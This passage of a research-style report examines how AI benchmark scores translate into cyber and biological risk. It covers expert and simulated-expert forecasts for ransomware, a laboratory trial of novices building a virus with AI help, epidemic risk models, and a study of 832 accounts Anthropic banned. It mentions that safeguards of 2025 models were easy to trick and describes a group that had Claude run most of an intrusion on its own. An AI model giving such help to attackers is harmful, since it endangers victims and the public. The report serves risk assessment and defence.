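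Murray and colleagues also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, since disagreeing with the group is some reason to be less certain. The correlation between width and distance varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some were much better than others at matching their confidence to the amount of disagreement. This doesn't show whose estimates were accurate, because the whole group may have been wrong.

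Two experts' answers looked odd. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it. The other gave the same estimate for all five tasks. This may not be a mistake, because an expert who thinks a benchmark is irrelevant to a parameter should give the same answer whatever the score.

### Why BountyBench had a larger effect

The experts' estimates rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task for parameters linked to BountyBench than for those linked to Cybench. Murray and colleagues offer two possible explanations. BountyBench may be more relevant to its parameters because it uses flaws in real software, or the five BountyBench tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty. In the second case, the steeper rise would be little evidence of the benchmark's quality.

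The parameters could also explain it. BountyBench was linked to the number of gangs and the number of attempts, which have no upper limit, and to getting into a network, where AI could still help a lot. Cybench was linked to ransoms and recovery costs, which depend heavily on the victim, and to encryption, which already succeeded 80 per cent of the time. No parameter was linked to both benchmarks, so the study cannot separate the effect of the benchmark from the effect of the parameter. Asking the experts about the same parameter twice, once with each benchmark, would help separate the two effects.

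### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five roles, including a malware analyst, a network defender and a former intelligence officer. For each estimate, they told the model the baseline and asked it to break the benchmark task into steps and judge how hard these were. The model then made a first estimate with a range, considered what that range implied and gave a final answer. They used a single round because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates. One human specialist then checked all the results for implausible values.

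On the shared ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower than the human ones. These differences multiply, so if the simulated experts had put the number of gangs, the attempts and the damage each 50 per cent below the human figures, their estimate of total harm would have been an eighth as large.

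The simulated and human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated experts resemble the more cautious human ones and that their totals may be too low. Part of the gap comes from a few very high human estimates, which pulled the human average above the middle half of the distribution. The human figures are also judgements, so the comparison doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

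The comparison at the late-2025 level was also slightly uneven. The humans had considered only five tasks per benchmark and the simulated experts ten, so the human version placed the AI at a Cybench puzzle with a first solve time of 11 minutes instead of 43. For BountyBench, the study ranks the task chosen for the human version 13th in difficulty in one place and 16th in another. If it is 16th, it lies above the level of 14 calculated for the best agent, and the humans were estimating the effect of too strong a model. These differences cannot explain the gap at saturation, where both groups considered the same tasks.

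Simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. In the table above, the chance that a victim pays rises to 34 per cent and then returns to 30 per cent at saturation. The instructions said that the AI could solve every easier task as well, so the estimate should not fall if the estimator follows them. The simulated experts may have been judging how relevant each task was to the attack, or they may have judged its difficulty more accurately than the official ranking does. Human experts gave estimates that rose more smoothly, but they saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give a higher number each time.

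The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. Their agreement is not very reassuring, because they were not independent: all five were the same model with different instructions.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put the ransomware questions to panels of two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz also co-authored the original study. Across this study and two others they repeated, the panels agreed with human experts on most quantities, and some of the largest differences were again on open-ended counts. An ambiguous question caused one systematic gap in the ransomware study. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran it again, the estimates became consistent.

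Being able to repeat a question so easily is an advantage, since few human panels would reconvene to answer one reworded question. Some of the differences Murray's team found may also have come from wording. But if an analyst rewords a question until the simulated answers match the human ones, the match is no longer evidence that the method works.

Lorenz and Fritz also tested the models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's benchmark score and asked a panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. The two models' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other scores. However, the panels' ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark. The test shows that language models can estimate the score of an AI agent they know something about, but they have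 far less data to learn from when estimating how many criminals will use that agent.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought simulated experts could replace or supplement human experts, and recommended using them in a structured process like the one for people. At present, supplementing human experts seems much easier to defend. It would be sensible to have simulated experts estimate the probabilities, since their answers there were close to the human ones, and save the scarce human experts for the quantities.

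### Results across the nine scenarios

Estimated total risk was higher at the late-2025 level than at the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, where, according to the simulated experts, AI could already help write personal emails and gather information about victims. Estimated risk was higher still at saturation. Uplift had no clear relationship to the attackers' skill, so the results do not support the claim that AI mainly helps novices or the claim that it mainly helps experts.

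In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time could mislead attackers or slow them down. They thought a top state unit would mostly avoid such problems, but small reductions in several parameters still produced a noticeable fall when multiplied together.

Murray and colleagues think the fall came partly from the width of the estimated ranges. Many baseline parameters have lopsided ranges, with a small chance of a very high value. The simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same or rises.

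For quantities, the study uses a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. In an invented example, the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $1 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $10 million, so the average is (0.5 + 4 + 10) / 6, or about $2.4 million. A simulated expert then estimates that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.1 million, but gives a range of $0.6 million to $2 million. The new average is (0.6 + 4.4 + 2) / 6, or about $1.2 million. The average damage in the model therefore falls by about half, even though the expert expected AI to make the attack more damaging.

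The same effect probably reduced the estimated uplift in some of the other scenarios, where increases in other parameters hid it. One remedy would be to have the same simulated experts also estimate the baseline, so that any tendency to give narrow ranges would affect both sides of the comparison.

The paired scenarios gave little evidence that AI leads attackers to bigger targets. In the ransomware models, the number of gangs attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. In the sabotage models, the number of attackers rose more for large utilities than for small ones, especially at saturation, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

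Murray and colleagues warn against using the figures directly for decisions "without further validation". They think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to deal with first. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were low, so they may underestimate uplift most in scenarios where AI mainly increases the number of attacks or the damage. This could change the ranking of the scenarios as well as the size of the risk estimates.

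### Which parameters account for the uplift

When AI raises several parameters at once, Murray and colleagues divide the extra risk among them using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Each parameter's share is the average increase in risk from changing it from its baseline to its new value, taken over every order in which the parameters could change.

Normally, the amount of harm attributed to each parameter depends on the order in which the parameters change. Suppose that AI doubles both the number of attackers and their chance of success, so that harm rises from $10 million to $40 million. Whichever parameter changes first adds $10 million, and the other then adds $20 million. Murray's team avoid this by working with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Doubling a parameter then contributes the same amount whenever it happens, and each parameter's share is the logarithm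 of the factor by which it increased, divided by the sum of these logarithms for all the parameters.

For the recovery costs in the ransomware table at the late-2025 level, this method attributes about 60 per cent of the uplift to the chance of success, 22 per cent to the number of gangs, and about 9 or 10 per cent each to the attempts and the cost of recovery. Among the attack steps, running malicious code contributes the most, at about 24 per cent. This calculation uses the most likely values, whereas the study uses averages from its sampled distributions, so the study's shares will differ.

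The number of attempts per attacker did not have the largest share in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts reasoned that more attacks would bring a greater risk of arrest and require more servers and other infrastructure. Among the attack steps, the largest contributions generally came from getting into the network, running code, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and causing the final damage, though even these varied a great deal. Getting into the network was among the most important steps in many of the models, but in some its chance of success fell, possibly because of the same narrowing of ranges.

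The human experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario suggest that each step's contribution changes as AI improves. With late-2025 AI, most of the increase in the chance of success came from gaining administrator rights, and moving between machines contributed little. At saturation, the contributions were more even. A company that chose its defences using only the late-2025 results might therefore neglect a step where AI will soon help attackers more.

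The shares are negative for parameters that fell, but their absolute values add up to 100 per cent in every scenario, however small the uplift. A step responsible for half of a 10 per cent increase in risk therefore has the same share as one responsible for half of a tenfold increase. A defender would also need to consider the total uplift and the cost of making each step harder. Stopping attackers from getting in may be worthwhile even if AI has hardly changed that step, because an attack that fails there cannot reach later steps.

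## Biology: test scores, laboratory trials and forecasts

The cyber risk models rely almost entirely on expert judgement to convert a test score into expected harm. In biology, researchers have measured some of the steps between the two directly. They have compared AI models with virologists on written tests, run a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work with and without AI, and asked forecasters how such results change the chance of an epidemic. OpenAI's model o3 took the main virology test and was also available to novices in the trial, so its score can be linked to some of the later steps.

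### Written tests and what they leave out

The best-known biology benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts wrote its questions, which are about troubleshooting virology experiments and require a person or model to select the correct statements from a list. SecureBio, whose benchmarks include this test, reports in its *2025 in Review* that all the leading developers have cited its benchmarks in documents for major releases. SecureBio also says that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question".

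By April 2025, o3 matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of a 2025 study. Zhang notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model released in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 in OpenAI's own tests of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. The best models in that comparison came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Models have improved much since then, so matching specialists on written tests no longer distinguishes the best ones.

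Such a test can't show whether someone has steady hands or can tell by eye that cells are unhealthy. Its questions are also written in an expert's vocabulary, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. An attacker would also have to want to cause an epidemic, obtain materials and avoid detection.

The overall success rate also depends on how long attackers keep trying. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in a month of work, about 32 per cent would carry on for three months and 8 per cent for a year. In a survey he uses, the median respondent gave science graduates a 0.8 per cent chance of making a virus after three months of effort and 7 per cent after twelve. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would therefore have to help people succeed within a few months, before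 most give up.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with the practical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. Between June and August 2025, these novices worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The models had the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests switched off.

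The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that laboratories commonly work with. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

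| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

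The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, and slightly fewer people in the AI group succeeded. The secondary results mostly favoured the AI group, which had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

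These secondary findings are suggestive at best. The significant result for growing cells leaves out 25 people who missed too many sessions, and it is one of many comparisons, some of which would probably look significant by chance. Hong and colleagues also chose the model behind the estimate of 1.42 after seeing the data. Still, the results are consistent with each other. AI seems to have helped people start and make progress, without helping many more of them finish within eight weeks.

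The participants' behaviour suggests some reasons. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got the DNA sequences and supplies wrong for assembling DNA. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold the equipment. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

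### What the null result rules out

Few people finished the core tasks in either group, so the trial had little power to find a difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

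Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying and then test whether the data exclude it. Their example is a fivefold improvement. The trial is informative by that standard because the interval for its main outcome ends at 2.62, below that threshold. In absolute terms, the counts are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by about ten percentage points or raising it by about seven.

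A factor of 2.6 is large for a risk model, though, because the expected harm from novices would rise by the same factor. An analyst should therefore enter the estimate with its interval rather than a factor of 1.

The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025 and to people with four hours of training in using them. Later models make fewer mistakes, and their users have had more practice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as a worst-case estimate. But success was also easier for the participants than it would be for an attacker, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to hide, and never had to join the separate tasks into one continuous process.

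The participants could use several rival models as well as o3, which had matched the best team of virologists on the written test. Access to these models did not measurably help novices finish the laboratory work. The test may still have measured o3's knowledge correctly, but the result suggests that lack of knowledge was only one of the obstacles, or that novices couldn't get the knowledge out of the model.

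### Trials on paper

Most earlier trials used written or planning tasks, which are cheaper and safer. In a 2023 RAND study, which Righetti uses as a reference point, teams of three with only internet access wrote plans for a biological attack. Their plans averaged 3.5 out of 9, which is "problematic" on the grading scale. The few hands-on studies before Hong's were short or had at most ten participants.

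*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a larger trial on computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy spent two months answering written and multiple-choice questions from benchmarks including the Virology Capabilities Test. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, did longer tasks, usually one each. The results from the first group may not hold for novices in general because it had only ten people, even though they answered many questions. Some participants had previously tested language models or written prompts for them, so they may have got more out of AI than a typical beginner would.

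Another weakness of written trials is that a novice with a good model can copy its answer, in which case the trial measures the model again rather than what the person can do. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend including a condition in which the AI works alone, which would reveal this. In a laboratory trial, the novice must carry out the physical work, so written trials probably show more uplift than laboratory trials for the same model.

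AI companies also run uplift trials. Vaccaro and colleagues find that studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked control conditions or used methods too different to compare. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had earlier described research on the subject as often speculative and limited in its methods and transparency. It also concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the criticism of the methods still applies to many of the studies.

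Since a large trial takes months and models change faster than that, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

*predicted uplift = weight 1 × score on benchmark 1 + weight 2 × score on benchmark 2 + …*

Researchers would estimate the weights from past trials and run a new trial only as a spot check, or when the predicted uplift was worryingly high. Data would then replace much of the expert judgement used in the cyber models. However, estimating even a few weights requires many trials with different models on comparable tasks. Biology has one large laboratory trial, and its participants switched freely between models.

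### Forecasts that start from a test score

Without such data, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to link test scores to the risk of an epidemic in a single judgement. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how this would change if tests in early 2026 showed that AI had certain abilities. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

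Most participants did not expect this to happen until after 2030, but o3 did it within months of the survey. Taken literally, the forecast means that the annual risk is already five times the baseline.

The forecast increase in risk may be quite different from how much the ability itself adds. An expert who expects the ability to arrive after 2030, and is told to suppose that it exists in early 2026, will probably infer that AI in general has advanced much faster than expected. Part of the increase may then reflect the other things such an AI could do.

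The experts' answers also seem inconsistent. They put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, which is slightly lower than their estimate for a high score on a written test. The difference could be due to chance, but one would expect a much higher estimate for the virus scenario because it is a far more direct danger. The experts may have had trouble distinguishing a large increase in risk from a very large one.

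The experts were more optimistic about safeguards. In the scenario with half of non-experts, their estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent if developers kept their models' weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. If the experts are right, a risk model that leaves out safeguards could overstate the risk about threefold.

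### What forecasters expected from the trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed forecasters on a question with a known answer. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong's trial before the trial was published.

| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
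| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences could be due to chance. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. The same errors would affect a risk model, because analysts rely on such specialists to estimate how often novices succeed.

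Forecasters thought AI would take at least five years longer than it did to match virologists on written tests, but they also expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. It is harder for an analyst to correct for experts who underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate what those scores mean than for experts who always err in the same direction.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results. o3 had matched the virologists well before then, which earlier forecasters had said would raise the risk to 1.5 per cent. The two groups were mostly different people answering slightly different questions, but the gap is wide enough to cast doubt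 on the earlier figure.

The forecasters then considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3 per cent if AI still made no difference, and 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks. By these estimates, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubles the risk. The risk rises less than the uplift partly because the definition includes accidental leaks from professional laboratories, which do not involve novices. The forecasters expected success rates with AI of only 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030. These figures could easily be too low, since earlier forecasts lagged far behind the models' test scores.

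### From a trial result to expected deaths

Righetti replaces the single overall judgement with a calculation. It covers one narrow scenario, in which up to five people, acting without the direction of a terrorist organisation or a state, build a known virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The calculation multiplies six quantities:

*expected annual deaths = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic*

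The first quantity is the number of people who could afford the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory, which a trial can help measure. Operational success is the share of those who could also obtain materials and avoid being caught. (Righetti's summary tables label this row as the share who are caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as a success rate.) Willingness is the share of capable people who would make a serious attempt in a given year.

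Righetti then supposes a trial finds that, with AI, the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus in the laboratory within three months rises by ten percentage points. He also supposes that AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9. The table gives his estimates before and after these changes, and the last column is the product of the estimates in each row.

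| Group | People | Laboratory success | Operational success | Attempts per million capable people a year | Capable attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.0060 → 0.0121 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |
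| Total | | | | | 0.0081 → 0.0568 |

Righetti gives each release a 20 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic, so the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16 to 1.14 per cent. His own simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every quantity, give 0.15 and 1.05 per cent. Biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the capable attempts before the change, but graduates account for 60 per cent afterwards because there are so many of them.

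Only one of these changes comes from the trial. Righetti assumes that an AI this helpful to graduates would also help the other two groups, and that more people without PhDs would try if they thought they could succeed. Adding the changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Changes included | Annual chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
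| Laboratory success also rises in the other groups | 0.69% |
| Willingness also doubles among people without PhDs | 1.14% |

The trial result accounts for about a third of the increase, and the assumption that willingness doubles accounts for nearly half. Without any gain in skill, the same doubling would add only about 0.04 percentage points, because so few people could act on it. Righetti stresses this interaction between skill and willingness. In his simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise.

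The evidence on willingness is also the weakest in the model. A count of past plots by people who might have chosen an epidemic weapon suggests about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Righetti's comparison, the rate of attempts to assassinate American presidents, suggests about 0.1. He uses 0.03. If the other estimates stayed the same and graduates' willingness still doubled, the annual epidemic risk with AI would be about 0.7 per cent using the lower starting figure and about 2.7 per cent using the higher one.

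The estimate of operational success is another weak point. Righetti adjusts the figure for novices up to 50 per cent in his text but uses 26 per cent in his tables. With 50 per cent, the risk with AI would be about 2 per cent a year. He also leaves this figure unchanged when AI improves attack plans. He reasons that AI would bring less able people through the laboratory stage, and that its help with planning would roughly make up for their lower ability. The planning test therefore has no visible effect on the result, however much AI improves the plans.

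Righetti assumes that an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, based on natural pandemics. His headline figures are 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, a difference he values at about $100 billion. Multiplying his estimates directly gives roughly 4,000 and 28,000. The headline figures are lower because they are medians of his simulations, and a few enormous simulated epidemics raise the average. Cost-benefit analysis normally requires the average loss, so a government doing one would need the higher figures.

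Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent a year, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. This is fairly close to Righetti's result, but the reviewers had first read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Parry's forecasters, who considered a different trial and a deadlier outbreak, expected a much smaller effect. They added 0.4 percentage points of risk for 20 points of extra laboratory success, while Righetti adds 0.9 points for 10.

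Better trials could narrow the range for laboratory success, but no trial can measure how many people would want to start an epidemic. Righetti, a senior author on Hong's study, expects this number to remain harder to estimate than the other quantities, though he thinks government agencies with access to private information may be able to do better.

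## How many attacks, how much damage, and what real attacks show

Hacking tests offer little evidence about how many attackers there are, how many attempts each one makes or how much damage a successful attack does. Biological risk models have a similar gap, because no laboratory trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

Someone who could run a ransomware gang still has to decide that the money is worth the risk of prison. AI could let a gang attack more often if the gang spends most of its time writing malicious software, but it would help less if most of that time goes to negotiating ransoms and laundering money. The damage from an attack depends on whether the victim has working backups and whether it pays the ransom.

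Policing can change all three quantities. In February 2024, police took down the ransomware group LockBit and discovered that it had kept stolen data it had promised victims it would delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes this as a lesson for victims who are considering paying. AI benchmarks could not have predicted the takedown or the group's return two years later, when Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) ranked it fourth, with 163 victims in three months.

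An analyst also has to decide what counts as an attempt. A phishing campaign may send thousands of emails, only a few of which lead to an attack. In their model of criminals who steal passwords to sell, Murray and colleagues assume that preparing the campaign always succeeds, and they model what happens to each target afterwards. If AI improves the emails, experts have to remember to include that improvement in a later step. Much of the damage in this scenario comes later, when buyers use the stolen passwords. Murray and colleagues estimated this damage only roughly, and counted only buyers who use the passwords for ransomware.

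### Access to the model

The cyber risk models don't include a term for access, the chance that an attacker gets past an AI model's safeguards. Murray and colleagues left it out because even the leading AI models of 2025 were easy to trick.

The access term, the share of gangs that get past the safeguards, should multiply only the uplift from AI. In the small-company ransomware scenario, expected recovery costs were about $83 million a year without AI and $190 million with late-2025 AI. If only 20 per cent of gangs got past the safeguards, multiplying the whole $190 million by 0.2 would give $38 million, less than half the baseline. That would be wrong, because gangs without AI would go on attacking as before.

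At saturation, the expected cost is $445 million, so the uplift is $362 million. Multiplying the uplift by 0.2 leaves $72 million, and by 0.9 leaves $326 million. The second column of the table adds these amounts to the baseline. The third column shows the result if gangs who can't get past the safeguards instead use a freely downloadable model with late-2025 abilities.

| Gangs with access to the best model | Annual cost if the others use no AI | Annual cost if the others use a free model |
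|---|---|---|
| 20% | $155 million | $241 million |
| 90% | $409 million | $420 million |
| 100% | $445 million | $445 million |

Cutting access from 90 to 20 per cent prevents about $250 million of damage a year if the excluded gangs have no alternative, but only about $180 million if they can use the free model. A company that ignored the free model would overestimate the benefit of its safeguards.

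A single access figure is also too simple for an attack with many steps. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safeguards block requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. The company sends some requests that could help either attackers or defenders through a programme for verified security professionals. An attacker might be refused help with encryption but get an answer to an innocent-looking question about a network. A more detailed risk model would need a separate access term for each step. Tests of how often people get round an AI model's restrictions could help estimate these terms, although a professional tester may succeed more often than a typical criminal.

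### Defences and victims that change

The risk models also leave out new defences, but attackers and defenders both adapt. The gang Cl0p, for example, used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them, but increasingly it only steals them. A model that covers only attacks that do both would show fewer attackers after such a change, even if the gang did as much harm as before.

Victims have also become less willing to pay. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports on ransom negotiations that the security company GuidePoint handled. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of clients who paid fell from 50 to 21 per cent, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. The expected payment per case therefore fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. The sample is small, with 29 cases and about six payments in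 the later quarter, but Coveware also recorded its lowest payment rate ever in the second quarter of 2026.

The simulated experts had expected late-2025 AI to raise the chance of payment in the small-company scenario from 30 to 34 per cent, but the actual payment rate fell. AI may still have helped gangs demand more. Arete (2026), another company that responds to attacks, reports that gangs increasingly seem to use AI to search stolen data for information that gives them leverage.

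### Baselines built from patchy data

The baselines are uncertain too. Murray and colleagues need data on failed attacks as well as successful ones, but attackers mainly publicise their successes. Different sources often give very different values for the same statistic.

In the small-company scenario, for example, the estimate starts from 32 gangs of the right size and type and assumes that 29 per cent of them get in by exploiting a software flaw. Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations that had suffered ransomware attacks and found that exploited flaws were the cause in 18 per cent of cases. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) gives 31 per cent for data breaches of all kinds. The Sophos figure would give about six gangs and the Verizon figure about ten. Expected harm is proportional to the number of gangs, so using the Verizon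 figure instead of the Sophos one raises the harm estimate by about 70 per cent.

The baseline may also include some use of AI. Much of the data covers the last two or three years, and Murray and colleagues consider this to be before criminals widely adopted AI. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5 per cent of the hacking puzzles in Cybench in May 2024. However, a criminal could still have used a model that was bad at these puzzles to write emails or simple programs.

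If the baseline does include help from AI, the risk model counts that help twice. Suppose AI was already responsible for 10 per cent of the $83 million. The baseline without AI would be about $75 million, and the same proportional uplift from late-2025 AI would raise it to $171 million instead of $190 million. That error is fairly small compared with the uncertainty about the number of gangs.

For attacks that have never happened, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. Experts would have to estimate the number of such attacks directly. Even ten years without an attack would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of up to 0.3 a year, and this limit would apply only to the period before attackers had strong AI. An attack that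 nobody has thought of is even harder to estimate, because it would not be in the model. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues argue that new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months, but this argument is weaker for longer forecasts.

### What 832 banned accounts did

Company records show what some attackers ask AI to do. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account did and matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue that the cyber risk models also use.

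Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. Sixty-nine per cent used AI to develop capabilities, nearly always malicious software, and 65 per cent used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network (lateral movement).

This pattern roughly fits the human experts' estimate that late-2025 AI helped little with moving between machines in the ransomware scenario. But how often attackers use AI for a step is weak evidence of how much it helps them. A criminal may ask for help with malicious software just to save a few hours, while rare help inside a network could decide whether an attack succeeds. Anthropic may also have banned some users before they reached the later steps, and others may have used different tools for those steps.

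Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100, made up of three parts:

- **Threat, up to 35 points.** This covers the user's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, along with other intelligence about the user. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and tools.
- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points.** This covers how much the model could help with the request and how the user had access to it. Tools that let the model act by itself score highest.
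- **Impact, up to 30 points.** This covers the actual or possible consequences, as judged by automated classifiers and human investigators.

The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers' use of AI is becoming more dangerous, and they did see more requests for work inside networks. They acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the rise. The vulnerability score could also rise when a new model becomes more helpful, even if users ask for the same things. The rise is some evidence of growing risk per account, but it does not measure growth in the number of attackers or the damage they do.

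Neither technical skill nor the number of techniques predicted the score well. Skill counted towards the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before measuring its correlation with the remaining points, which was 0.28. The correlation between the number of techniques and the score was 0.27. Each would explain only 7 or 8 per cent of the variation in scores between accounts. Similarly, uplift had no clear relationship to the attackers' skill in the nine cyber models.

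Selection could have weakened the measured link between skill and danger, though, because the study includes only users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. If the most skilled attackers hide well or run models on their own computers, the data will be missing many people who are both skilled and dangerous.

Using AI for lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. Accounts that did this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since Guru and colleagues give the highest risk weights to work inside a network.

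One espionage group scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. It stood out for using a system that let Claude carry out most of an attack by itself, including finding machines, stealing passwords and moving through the victims' networks. A human chose the general direction and controlled the final removal of data. ATT&CK has no category for this kind of automation. A risk model built from ATT&CK tactics would have to include the effect elsewhere, probably in the number of attempts, because one operator could supervise several attacks at once.

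The study can't supply that number, because one person may open several accounts and Anthropic sees only its own users. The study also doesn't compare the criminals it covers with similar criminals who did not use AI, a comparison an analyst would need to estimate uplift.

Surveys of victims cover more companies' models. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis, in which 84 per cent of the victims said that attackers had used AI. Victims can rarely see how an attacker wrote the software, so many of these answers are probably guesses. Even if every answer was correct, the attacks might have succeeded without AI.

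### Predictions that could turn out wrong

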